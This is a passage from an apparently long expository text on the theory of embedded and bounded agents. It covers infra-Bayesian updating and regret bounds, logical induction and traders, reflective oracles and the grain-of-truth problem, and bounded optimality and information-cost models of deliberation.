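- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

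The agent has no probabilities for the two environments. When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" is best in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, which leaves two plans. The table gives the average reward of each, calculated before the toss.

| What the agent says if it sees heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

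The better plan is to say "tails". If the coin lands heads, and the agent applies Bayes' law to each environment and forgets the rest, saying either word earns it 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The two choices look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the missing information in a second number. Each distribution in the set comes with a scale, which is the probability that it gave to what has happened, and an offset, which is the average reward it promised in the cases that didn't happen. After heads, both environments have a scale of 0.5. COPY has an offset of 0.5, because the agent would have earned 1 on tails half the time, and REVERSE HEADS has an offset of 0.25. Multiplying the reward for each word by the scale and adding the offset gives the same numbers as in the table, so the agent still says "tails". In symbols,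 if $L$ is 1 in the cases that fit the observation and 0 in the others, and $g$ is the reward, then

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the scale, $b$ is the offset and $\mu((1-L)g)$ is the average reward from the excluded cases. A final step shifts and stretches all the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. With only one distribution, the offset is the same for every choice and the rule reduces to Bayes' law.

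### Newcomb's problem

Planning for the worst also gives the theory a way to handle predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or together with a clear box that holds \$1,000. A predictor has put \$1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agents that take only the closed box end up with the \$1 million.

Kosoy and Appel give the agent a hypothesis in which the predictor can predict anything, but a false prediction gives the agent infinite reward. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if every prediction will be right and takes only the closed box. If the predictor is reliable, the agent never observes anything that conflicts with the infinite-reward rule. Kosoy later replaced the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event.

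The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are clear. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes whenever the second one is full, it leaves that box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never gets to test the prediction. The method works only if results don't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of occurring.

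### Regret bounds and a first implementation

For a hypothesis $C$, infra-Bayesian regret is the difference between the best reward that any policy could guarantee and the reward that the agent's policy $\pi$ guarantees:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in C}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U] \;-\; \min_{\mu\in C}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

An agent learns a class of hypotheses if its regret per step shrinks towards zero for each of them. In 2021 Kosoy told Filan that she and her collaborators had derived specific regret bounds only for toy settings. Later work, such as her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), focuses on uniform bounds, which hold for every hypothesis in a class at once.

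*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first working agent. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second lever, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first had paid more every time, because an opponent might lower the first lever's probability once the agent switched. Its regret is zero by the definition above, but regret measured against the best lever in the actual world can grow by 0.3 at every step indefinitely.

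Another test compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones. One lever paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents had to find out which was which. In risky worlds, pulling the better-paying lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probability for whether it was in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table chose whichever lever looked best at each step.

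| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat only the Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret was 99 times as high. Judging by the figures, pulling the better-paying lever probably lost the agent 9.6 on average in a risky world and gained it 0.4 in a safe one. If so, even a Bayesian that assigned risky worlds a probability of just over 4% would have avoided that lever once it had identified it.

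Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent Newcomb's problem with \$1 in the clear box and \$10 in the closed one. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. They had told it the payments and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

### Pessimism and computing cost

Critics of infra-Bayesianism object that people don't plan for the worst. A person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people rarely act on that possibility. Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. A hypothesis can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this limit holds.

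In the fair coin example, how much an infra-Bayesian agent gains depends on which sets it can consider. Suppose someone charges 45 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads. The Bayesian with two false hypotheses rightly buys when it is convinced of heads, but it would also pay 60 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent whose only set is "between 1/3 and 2/3" values a ticket at 33 cents and never buys, so it passes up an average gain of 5 cents per toss. If it can also consider "between 0.48 and 0.52", it can learn to value a ticket at about 48 cents and start buying.

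Narrower sets give better guarantees, but they are more likely to exclude the truth. A robot whose hypotheses allow drivers to do anything will never cross a road. To cross, it needs a hypothesis about how often drivers stop, and if that hypothesis is slightly wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. Some sceptics suspect that useful sets would have to be nearly as detailed as the Bayesian hypotheses they replace. No experiment has been large enough to settle this.

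The method also takes more computation than averaging, because the agent has to find the worst member of a set for every policy it considers. Aryal and colleagues reduce the work by storing only the corners of each set, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. This is practical for two levers, but the set of all distributions over the values of 20 bits has more than a million corners, one for each value. Their agent handles only problems with a few outcomes and no changing state, and they leave larger problems open. Kosoy has suggested that a logic built from these sets might be easier to compute with than ordinary logic, but said in 2021 that she and her colleagues had proved nothing about it.

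## How can an agent reason about facts it has no time to compute, including its own behaviour?

Someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π has all the information needed to work it out, but may not have the time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of being unsure what a computer will print. A person may know the program but not its input, perhaps because an unseen coin toss decided it, and then only observation will help. Or the program may print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the person can work out just by thinking.

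The laws of probability do not allow the second kind of uncertainty. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. An agent that obeys the laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every logical truth, so the agent must be logically omniscient. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

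The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together are certain to lose it money. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't, so only an omniscient agent is completely safe.

A limited agent's probabilities should change as it thinks. Andrew Critch, who worked on *Logical Induction*, illustrated this in a seminar by comparing a ten-sided die with a digit of √10.

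| Claim | After a minute | After a day | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The die shows 7, given a snapshot | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| The tenth digit of √10 is 7 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

An agent with only one belief state can still run out of time to compute a fact, so dividing a mind into separate belief states, as some philosophers do, does not explain every failure of omniscience.

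### Why updating on theorems fails

An agent might start with a prior over every way the sentences of arithmetic could be true or false, and update it by Bayes' law whenever someone proves a theorem. If the prior includes only the possibilities that are consistent with the axioms, it already gives every theorem a probability of 1, so the agent learns nothing from the proofs.

No program could compute such a prior anyway. If one could, it could also go through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic and add each sentence or its negation to a collection, whichever was more probable given the collection so far. The collection would always have positive probability, so it would never contradict itself or the axioms. The program would eventually settle every sentence. Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for ordinary arithmetic without contradicting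 itself or the axioms.

A computable prior therefore has to give some probability to inconsistent possibilities. The simplest one treats every basic sentence as an independent toss of a fair coin. Each proof then settles the sentences it concerns and doesn't change the probability of the rest. After learning a thousand digits of π, about a hundred of them 7s, the agent would still give the next digit a 50% chance of being a 7.

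Others have suggested applying the law about implications only after someone proves the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what probability a sentence should have before the proof, which is when the agent needs the probability.

### Prices and traders

Their own theory, logical induction, allows an agent's beliefs to be inconsistent for a while, provided that no fast method can profit from the inconsistencies without limit. The agent's probability for a sentence is the price of a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true. The agent must buy and sell at its own prices, which it revises every day. The theory also needs:

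- A deductive process, which is a slow source of proofs. By day $n$ it has produced a finite set of theorems $D_n$, such as all those with proofs of at most $n$ characters.
- Traders, which are programs that see the prices and order shares. They must run in polynomial time, so a trader's computing time on day $n$ can't exceed some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$ steps.

Let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash it paid or received. Let $\mathbb{W}$ be a world, meaning a way of making every sentence true or false. On day $n$, a world is still plausible if simple and/or/not reasoning from $D_n$ doesn't rule it out. The trader's possible net worths are

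$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}.$$

The trader exploits the agent if these numbers have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader risks a finite amount and its possible gains are unlimited. The agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof is found on day 100, the trader has risked about \$50. From then on, every share it holds is worth \$1 and it gains another 50 cents a day without limit, so the agent is not a logical inductor.

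A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose shares in two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and the trader buys ten of each for \$5. If someone then proves that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least \$10, even if nobody ever finds out which. A trader can improve the agent's beliefs by correcting a single flaw, whereas each expert in a Bayesian average has to forecast everything the agent will observe.

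### How the agent sets its prices

The construction requires a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. If the only trader orders $3 - 5p$ shares of a sentence at a price of $p$ dollars, it buys below 60 cents and sells above, so the agent sets the price at 60 cents and the trader orders nothing. If the trader buys at every price, the agent sets the price at \$1, and the trader can't profit because a share never pays more than that. If it sells at every price, the agent sets the price at zero.

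When a trader deals in many sentences at once, a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a suitable list of prices exists. The agent searches for a list close enough to it that the trader's orders on day $n$ can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Over all days, the trader gains less than \$1.

The agent has to withstand every polynomial-time trader, so it combines them into one trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm. A program can list all the traders, and on day $n$ the firm uses the first $n$. The firm includes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and scales down orders that could lose more than the budget. The version of trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, the firm's total losses cannot exceed \$2.

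If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, on a smaller scale. But the agent sets its prices so that the firm gains less than \$1 in total, so no trader on the list can exploit the agent.

### A distant digit of π

Suppose that on day $n$ the agent considers whether a particular digit of π is a 7. The paper picks the digit's position with the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. In its usual form, the function gives positions 3, 7 and 61 on the first three days, and on the fourth day a number with far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. The agent can easily write down that question but cannot compute the answer in time.

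Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the digits look random to every polynomial-time trader and one in ten is a 7, the agent's price for the day's question approaches 10 cents. If the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could keep buying at that price and gain 2 cents a share on average. By never holding more than one share whose answer was still unknown, it would limit its risk while its profits grew without limit, which can't happen against a logical inductor. If the deductive process works out a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to \$0 or \$1.

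When a sequence of true statements has a pattern, the agent can learn to believe them long before anyone proves them. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For each input, the claim that the program will print one of these numbers is quick to write but slow to check. The agent's price for the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches \$1, even if running the program on the $n$th input takes until day $2^n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

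### Running time and the long run

This algorithm is too slow to use in practice, because each day it tries one list of prices after another, and for each list it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades. Thirty sentences have more than a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and should be compared with Solomonoff induction, which no program can compute.

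The guarantees also don't constrain the price on any particular day. The price of the distant digit approaches 10 cents, but it could be 90 cents for the first trillion days. No general formula can give the time the agent will take to learn. Suppose someone could calculate, for any theorem and any price below \$1, a deadline after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. Sentences that aren't theorems settle at prices below \$1, so each would eventually miss one of its deadlines. By waiting for either a proof or a missed deadline, one could find out whether any given sentence is provable, which Church proved no procedure can do.

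Even an agent with good prices can have a poor record. Suppose one distant digit of π decides the truth of a single sentence, another decides the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. An agent that can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. Partway through a group of a billion true sentences, it will look badly calibrated, even though no trader had a reliable way to do better.

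The agent can also learn only so much from examples. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true but has no proof, the agent's price for it will never approach \$1, however many even numbers the agent checks. A rule that did become certain in such cases would have to give up something else. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs with all three of these properties: they become certain of a general law once they cover all its instances, they avoid extremes without proof, and they are consistent in even a weak sense.

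### Beliefs about the agent's own beliefs

Since the agent is a program, it can price sentences about itself. One such sentence is "The price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 80 cents." If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it, but if the price is 90 cents, it is false and they should sell.

Wolpert's theorem shows that a device limited to "yes" and "no" can't correctly say whether its answer will be "no". A logical inductor can instead respond with a price, which represents a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence saying that the inductor's price for that same sentence on day $n$ will be below 80 cents. They prove that as $n$ grows, the price on day $n$ approaches 80 cents so closely that traders can't reliably tell which side of 80 it is on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a brain scanner and asks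 how likely the person is to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning.

The agent's prices are unbiased in the sense that, over a long series of these sentences, the proportion that are true keeps returning to about 80%, though the agent doesn't discover which ones are true. This result depends on the rule that traders' orders must change gradually with the price. If a trader could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, no price would stop it from trading.

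### The grain of truth problem

Self-reference causes more trouble when there are two agents. Suppose Alice predicts Bob by running his program, and Bob predicts Alice by running hers. Alice's copy of Bob starts a copy of Alice, which starts another copy of Bob, and so on without end. Neither agent ever makes a move, however fast their computers are.

If the agents were Bayesians, each would instead have a prior over the other's possible strategies. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such players in a game that repeats forever. They showed that if each player's prior gives the other's actual strategy some positive probability, which they called a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

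A grain of truth is realizability applied to other players. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies of players who believe that everyone else's strategy is in the set. Tiny sets with this property are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the example set cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. The best reply to any belief about such opponents is also in the set.

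Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this. The best reply can now be a more elaborate strategy outside the set, and adding that strategy changes the best replies again. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts, which is impossible for two players at once. AIXI has this problem because it is not in its own hypothesis space, so if two AIXIs played each other, neither would be in the other's hypothesis space.

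### Reflective oracles and matching pennies

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way for equally powerful agents to predict each other. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The programs can toss coins, and they can also question the oracle, so some questions are about programs that depend on its answers. For every question, the oracle $O$ must satisfy

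$$P(T(x) = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1, \qquad P(T(x) = 0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0,$$

where an answer of 1 means "yes". If the probability is exactly $p$, neither condition applies and the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle avoids contradictions because it can answer at random. In matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and otherwise Bob wins. Alice asks the oracle whether Bob's chance of showing heads is above 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is "yes". Bob asks the same question about Alice, and shows tails if the answer is "yes". Both programs finish because neither has to run the other.

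If Alice's chance of heads were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" to Bob, and he would always show tails. It would then have to answer "no" to Alice, so she would never show heads, a contradiction. A chance below 1/2 leads to the opposite contradiction. Alice's chance must therefore be exactly 1/2, and similar reasoning shows that Bob's is too. The oracle gives each of them a random answer, so both play the game's only Nash equilibrium, although neither program tosses a coin itself.

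Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that contains every strategy a program could follow, along with the best replies of Bayesian players. No program can be a reflective oracle, but one can be limit-computable, as AIXI can, which means a program could approach it through a series of guesses. To make its $k$th guess, the program considers only the first $k$ questions on a list of every question the oracle can be asked. It runs the program each question is about for $k$ steps and rejects answers that the results already contradict. It then moves to $k+1$ questions with finer probabilities.

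In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, concentrated on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that Bayesian players who know the game and repeat it forever converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

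A grain of truth may not be enough if players must also learn the rules of the game. A single bad move can do permanent damage, so a Bayesian player may avoid experimenting and never correct a false belief. Wyeth and colleagues show that players still converge if they use Thompson sampling, as the modified version of AIXI does.

### Agents that predict their own actions

These players predict everyone's actions except their own. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove the exception. AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only what it will observe. Their agent considers whole universes that contain it, and predicts both. At each step it assigns a probability to the pair

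$$P(a_k, e_k \mid \text{past}) = P(a_k \mid \text{past}) \times P(e_k \mid \text{past}, a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is its own next action and $e_k$ is the observation and reward that follow.

An agent's own behaviour then becomes evidence about other agents. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In classical game theory, each copy should defect, because neither copy's choice affects the other's. But a copy that is 80% sure the other will match its choice, whichever it makes, expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. With these rewards, it prefers to cooperate if it is more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure.

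Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential rule is rational for an embedded agent because similarities between agents are real features of the world. A causal theorist can accept that the copies will choose alike and still reply that each would have got more by defecting, given what the other did.

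The agent can expect other agents to resemble it without being told that they do. Two different agents might take 1,000 bits each to describe, or about 2,000 in total, while two copies of the same agent would take only slightly more than 1,000. Solomonoff's weighting favours shorter descriptions, so it strongly favours a universe with copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this weighting always gives positive mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment. That doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a small amount of information may leave the agent well short of being 71% sure.

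Reflective oracles can give agents a grain of truth, and such agents provably come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to other agents' choices. Those beliefs may still be false about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects might never find out that its opponents would have cooperated if it had.

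### Agents of equal and unlimited power

Reflective oracles solve the problem of two agents that each have to be more powerful than the other by giving both unlimited power. Such an agent is embedded in the sense that other agents can include it in their models, but unlike Emmy, it isn't short of memory or time. If Emmy ran the program that approximates the oracle, she would have to stop at some point and act on its current guess, without knowing whether that guess was final.

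The set of strategies includes those of weak agents, since it contains everything a program could do. The theory therefore covers how an unlimited agent should respond to a simple robot, but not how the robot should respond to anyone. It also assumes that the agents consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each ask which side of the road the other will use, and choose the same side. An oracle could consistently answer "left" to both or "right" to both, so drivers who consulted different oracles might collide.

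In defence of the theory, these results show that mutual prediction is not contradictory for ideal agents, as it might have been. Ideal theories can also lead to practical methods. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that many useful programs combine the forecasts of several experts and reward accuracy, as Solomonoff induction does.

The objection is weaker against logical induction, which is at least computable and can be scaled down. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the construction would still work with a more restricted set of traders, such as linear-time ones. A small agent could use just ten, one of which might check that the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to \$1. Those ten traders could not exploit the agent, but it would learn the frequency of 7s in π only if one of them checked for it. The agent must also compute more than its traders do, because it has to work out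 how they will respond to its prices before it sets them.

Logical induction also gives an agent no way to choose what to think about. The agent can't put more effort into Goldbach's conjecture when a decision depends on it, or stop computing a digit of π when the prize is too small to justify the work.

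## What does it mean to choose well within fixed limits?

Suppose someone offers a person \$10 for naming a distant digit of π. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth \$1 on average, and computing the digit adds \$9. If thinking costs \$1 a minute, computing the digit is worthwhile only if it takes less than nine minutes. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that rational agents should count such costs. An agent with what he called type I rationality maximises its expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) and treats thinking as free. Type II rationality also takes the cost of thinking into account.

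### The cost of deciding how long to think

The person may not know how long the digit will take, and estimating that takes time too. Before spending two minutes on an estimate, they should ask whether it is likely to save more than \$2. Answering that question also takes time, and so on without end. This problem is called the metareasoning regress, where metareasoning means reasoning about one's own reasoning.

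*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states the problem formally. An agent that lacks the resources to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest utility $U(\pi)$ might instead maximise $U(\pi) - C(\pi)$, where $C(\pi)$ is a penalty for the resources used to evaluate that policy. But this difference is another function of $\pi$, so maximising it is the same kind of problem and requires resources of its own. The new problem is usually harder, because the agent has to know the penalties as well as the utilities.

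Real programs stop after one level of reasoning about what to compute. Many chess programs, for example, use a simple rule to decide how far to look ahead. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, accept that such rules are useful but find no justification for them in Good's standard of type II rationality. Under that standard, a chess player must carry out whichever calculations lead to the best move within the time limit. A simple rule will sometimes pick the wrong calculations, which is always a mistake if each move is judged separately.

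### Judging programs instead of decisions

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to judge the agent's whole program. A cheap rule that sometimes goes wrong can still belong to the best program, because the program has to deal with every situation the agent will meet. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments, each with a probability. $V$ is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs program $l$ in those environments.

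The formula has no separate penalty for time spent thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long loses every tournament game on time and gets a low $V$.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs. At least one of them would get the best average result at chess against human grandmasters under tournament rules, so a machine can always meet the standard of running the best program it can hold. That program might spend some time working out how long to spend on a move, but only as much as improves its results.

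The definition doesn't help anyone find the program. Russell and Subramanian say they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for such a computer, and they solve a much smaller problem instead.

### The best program for a mail sorter

One example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its program is a sequence of ready-made rules, each of which takes a fixed time and recommends a bin. A rule's quality is the average reward for following its recommendation. When time runs out, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality rule it has finished.

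Suppose there are three rules, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The best program depends on the time pressure.

| Time pressure | Best program | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline at 6 seconds | 5-second rule | 0.5 |
| No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 | 7-second rule | 0.35 |
| Deadline equally likely at any moment up to 10 seconds | 5-second rule, alone or after the 2-second rule | 0.25 |

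With more rules to choose from, a sequence can beat any single rule. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that had 40 rules and received letters at random times. The best sequence and the best single rule both did best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular, because it usually had some answer ready when a letter came early.

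The designer doesn't need to know the rules in advance. If a learning method finds rules within 0.01 of the best for their running times, and estimates their quality to within 0.01, the program built from them will very probably score within 0.03 of the best one. The learning here happens outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian expected that an agent that had to learn within a program too small for its world would keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete, much like the agents that track a changing light.

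Limits can also change which behaviour is rational. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players without limits defect every time. Nothing after the last round can reward cooperation, so they defect there, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But Abraham Neyman proved that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A machine with fewer states than rounds, for instance, can't count to the last round.

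### Optimal up to a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a program that wastes a single step may fail the test. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $l$ meets it if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n$ above $n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}),$$

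where $V^*$ is a program's worst result in environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. In other words, a sufficiently fast machine would make the program at least as good as any rival on the original machine. Computer scientists allow the same kind of slack when they compare methods of sorting a list.

With this slack, one program can handle an unknown deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. Suppose time runs out after $t$ seconds. The first deadline on the list that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than $4t$. So after $t$ seconds, a machine four times as fast would have an answer as good as that of a program designed for a deadline of $t$. With the three rules above, the faster machine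 finishes the 2-second rule after half a second and the 7-second rule after 2.75 seconds.

A designer who can buy a faster chip may not mind a factor of four, but this result guarantees nothing for an agent that must use its existing machine. If $k$ is enormous, the standard is of little use to anyone.

Both standards also depend on the set of environments and, when $V$ is an average, on their probabilities. The designer has to supply these and may get them wrong. If the set omits the real environment, a program that is best on average over the set may do badly in the real world, so the problem of realizability arises again.

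### Agents that the world computes

Russell and Subramanian's machine is separate from its environment, which can't damage or reprogram it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in two stages. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, where other things can change them, while an outside computer still runs the code. They then remove the outside computer, so that the environment's own laws do the agent's computing. The best agent starts with the program

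$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

The agent's initial program is $\pi_1$, and $\pi_t$ is whatever the world has turned it into by step $t$. The probability of each change is $\rho$, the utility of the history so far is $u$, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 over all time. The formula no longer includes actions and observations, because they are now just changes that the agent and the rest of the world make to each other. It has no time limit, because the world determines how fast the agent runs. The only limit is $\tilde{l}$, the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write for the initial program, and the agent can grow after the first step.

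For example, suppose an agent in the Game of Life starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart", and each step in which the heart survives has a utility of 1. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. It may need to detect and avoid gliders, but it doesn't have to contain any representation of its goal.

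No agent can be best in every such world, even in the long run. For any given program, there is a world that always gives a reward of 0 to that program and 1 to every other.

### The need for an outside designer

Someone still has to compare the initial programs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that $\arg\max$ needs a function from options to results, which Alexei has but Emmy, who is part of her world, does not. A designer outside the world could work out what would follow from each program, but no agent inside the world is in that position.

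Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong when an agent has to choose between \$5 and \$10. If the agent is certain that it will take the \$5, the probability that it takes the \$10 is zero, so it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what the \$10 would be worth by Bayesian conditioning.

An agent that relies on proofs can do even worse. Suppose it takes the \$5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the \$10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the \$5, the statement "if it takes the \$10, it gets nothing" is true. Löb's theorem implies that an agent that searches long enough will find a proof of that statement and so take the \$5.

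Orseau and Ring partly concede the point about the designer, writing that only those who define the initial program exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. They also see an advantage in ranking agents by their results, because this works whether or not an agent reasons about itself. That is a reasonable defence of the formula as a standard for comparing agents. But Emmy can't use it to work out how to deliberate, and a designer with limited time still has to decide how long to search for a good program. The same is true of bounded optimality, so in both theories the regress moves from the agent to its designer.

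### Utility minus the cost of information

Another approach penalizes the agent according to how much thinking changes its behaviour. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with a prior policy $p_0(x)$, the probability that the agent would take each action $x$ without further thought. Thinking changes this to a new policy $p(x)$.

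They first ask what it costs to narrow down a set of possibilities, and make three assumptions:

- The cost depends only on the probability of what remains.
- It is higher when that probability is lower.
- If the agent narrows the possibilities in several steps, the costs of the steps add up.

Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions, so reaching something of probability $p$ requires $-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln p$ in resources, where $\beta$ is a constant. Narrowing eight equally likely options down to one, for example, requires three times as much as narrowing two down to one. Changing from policy $p_0$ to policy $p$ requires $1/\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$, which is zero if thinking leaves the policy unchanged. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

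The agent then maximises its expected utility minus this cost:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

Ortega and Braun call this a free energy difference, because the same expression appears in thermodynamics. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires $U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$ to be the same number for every action. Solving for $p(x)$ gives

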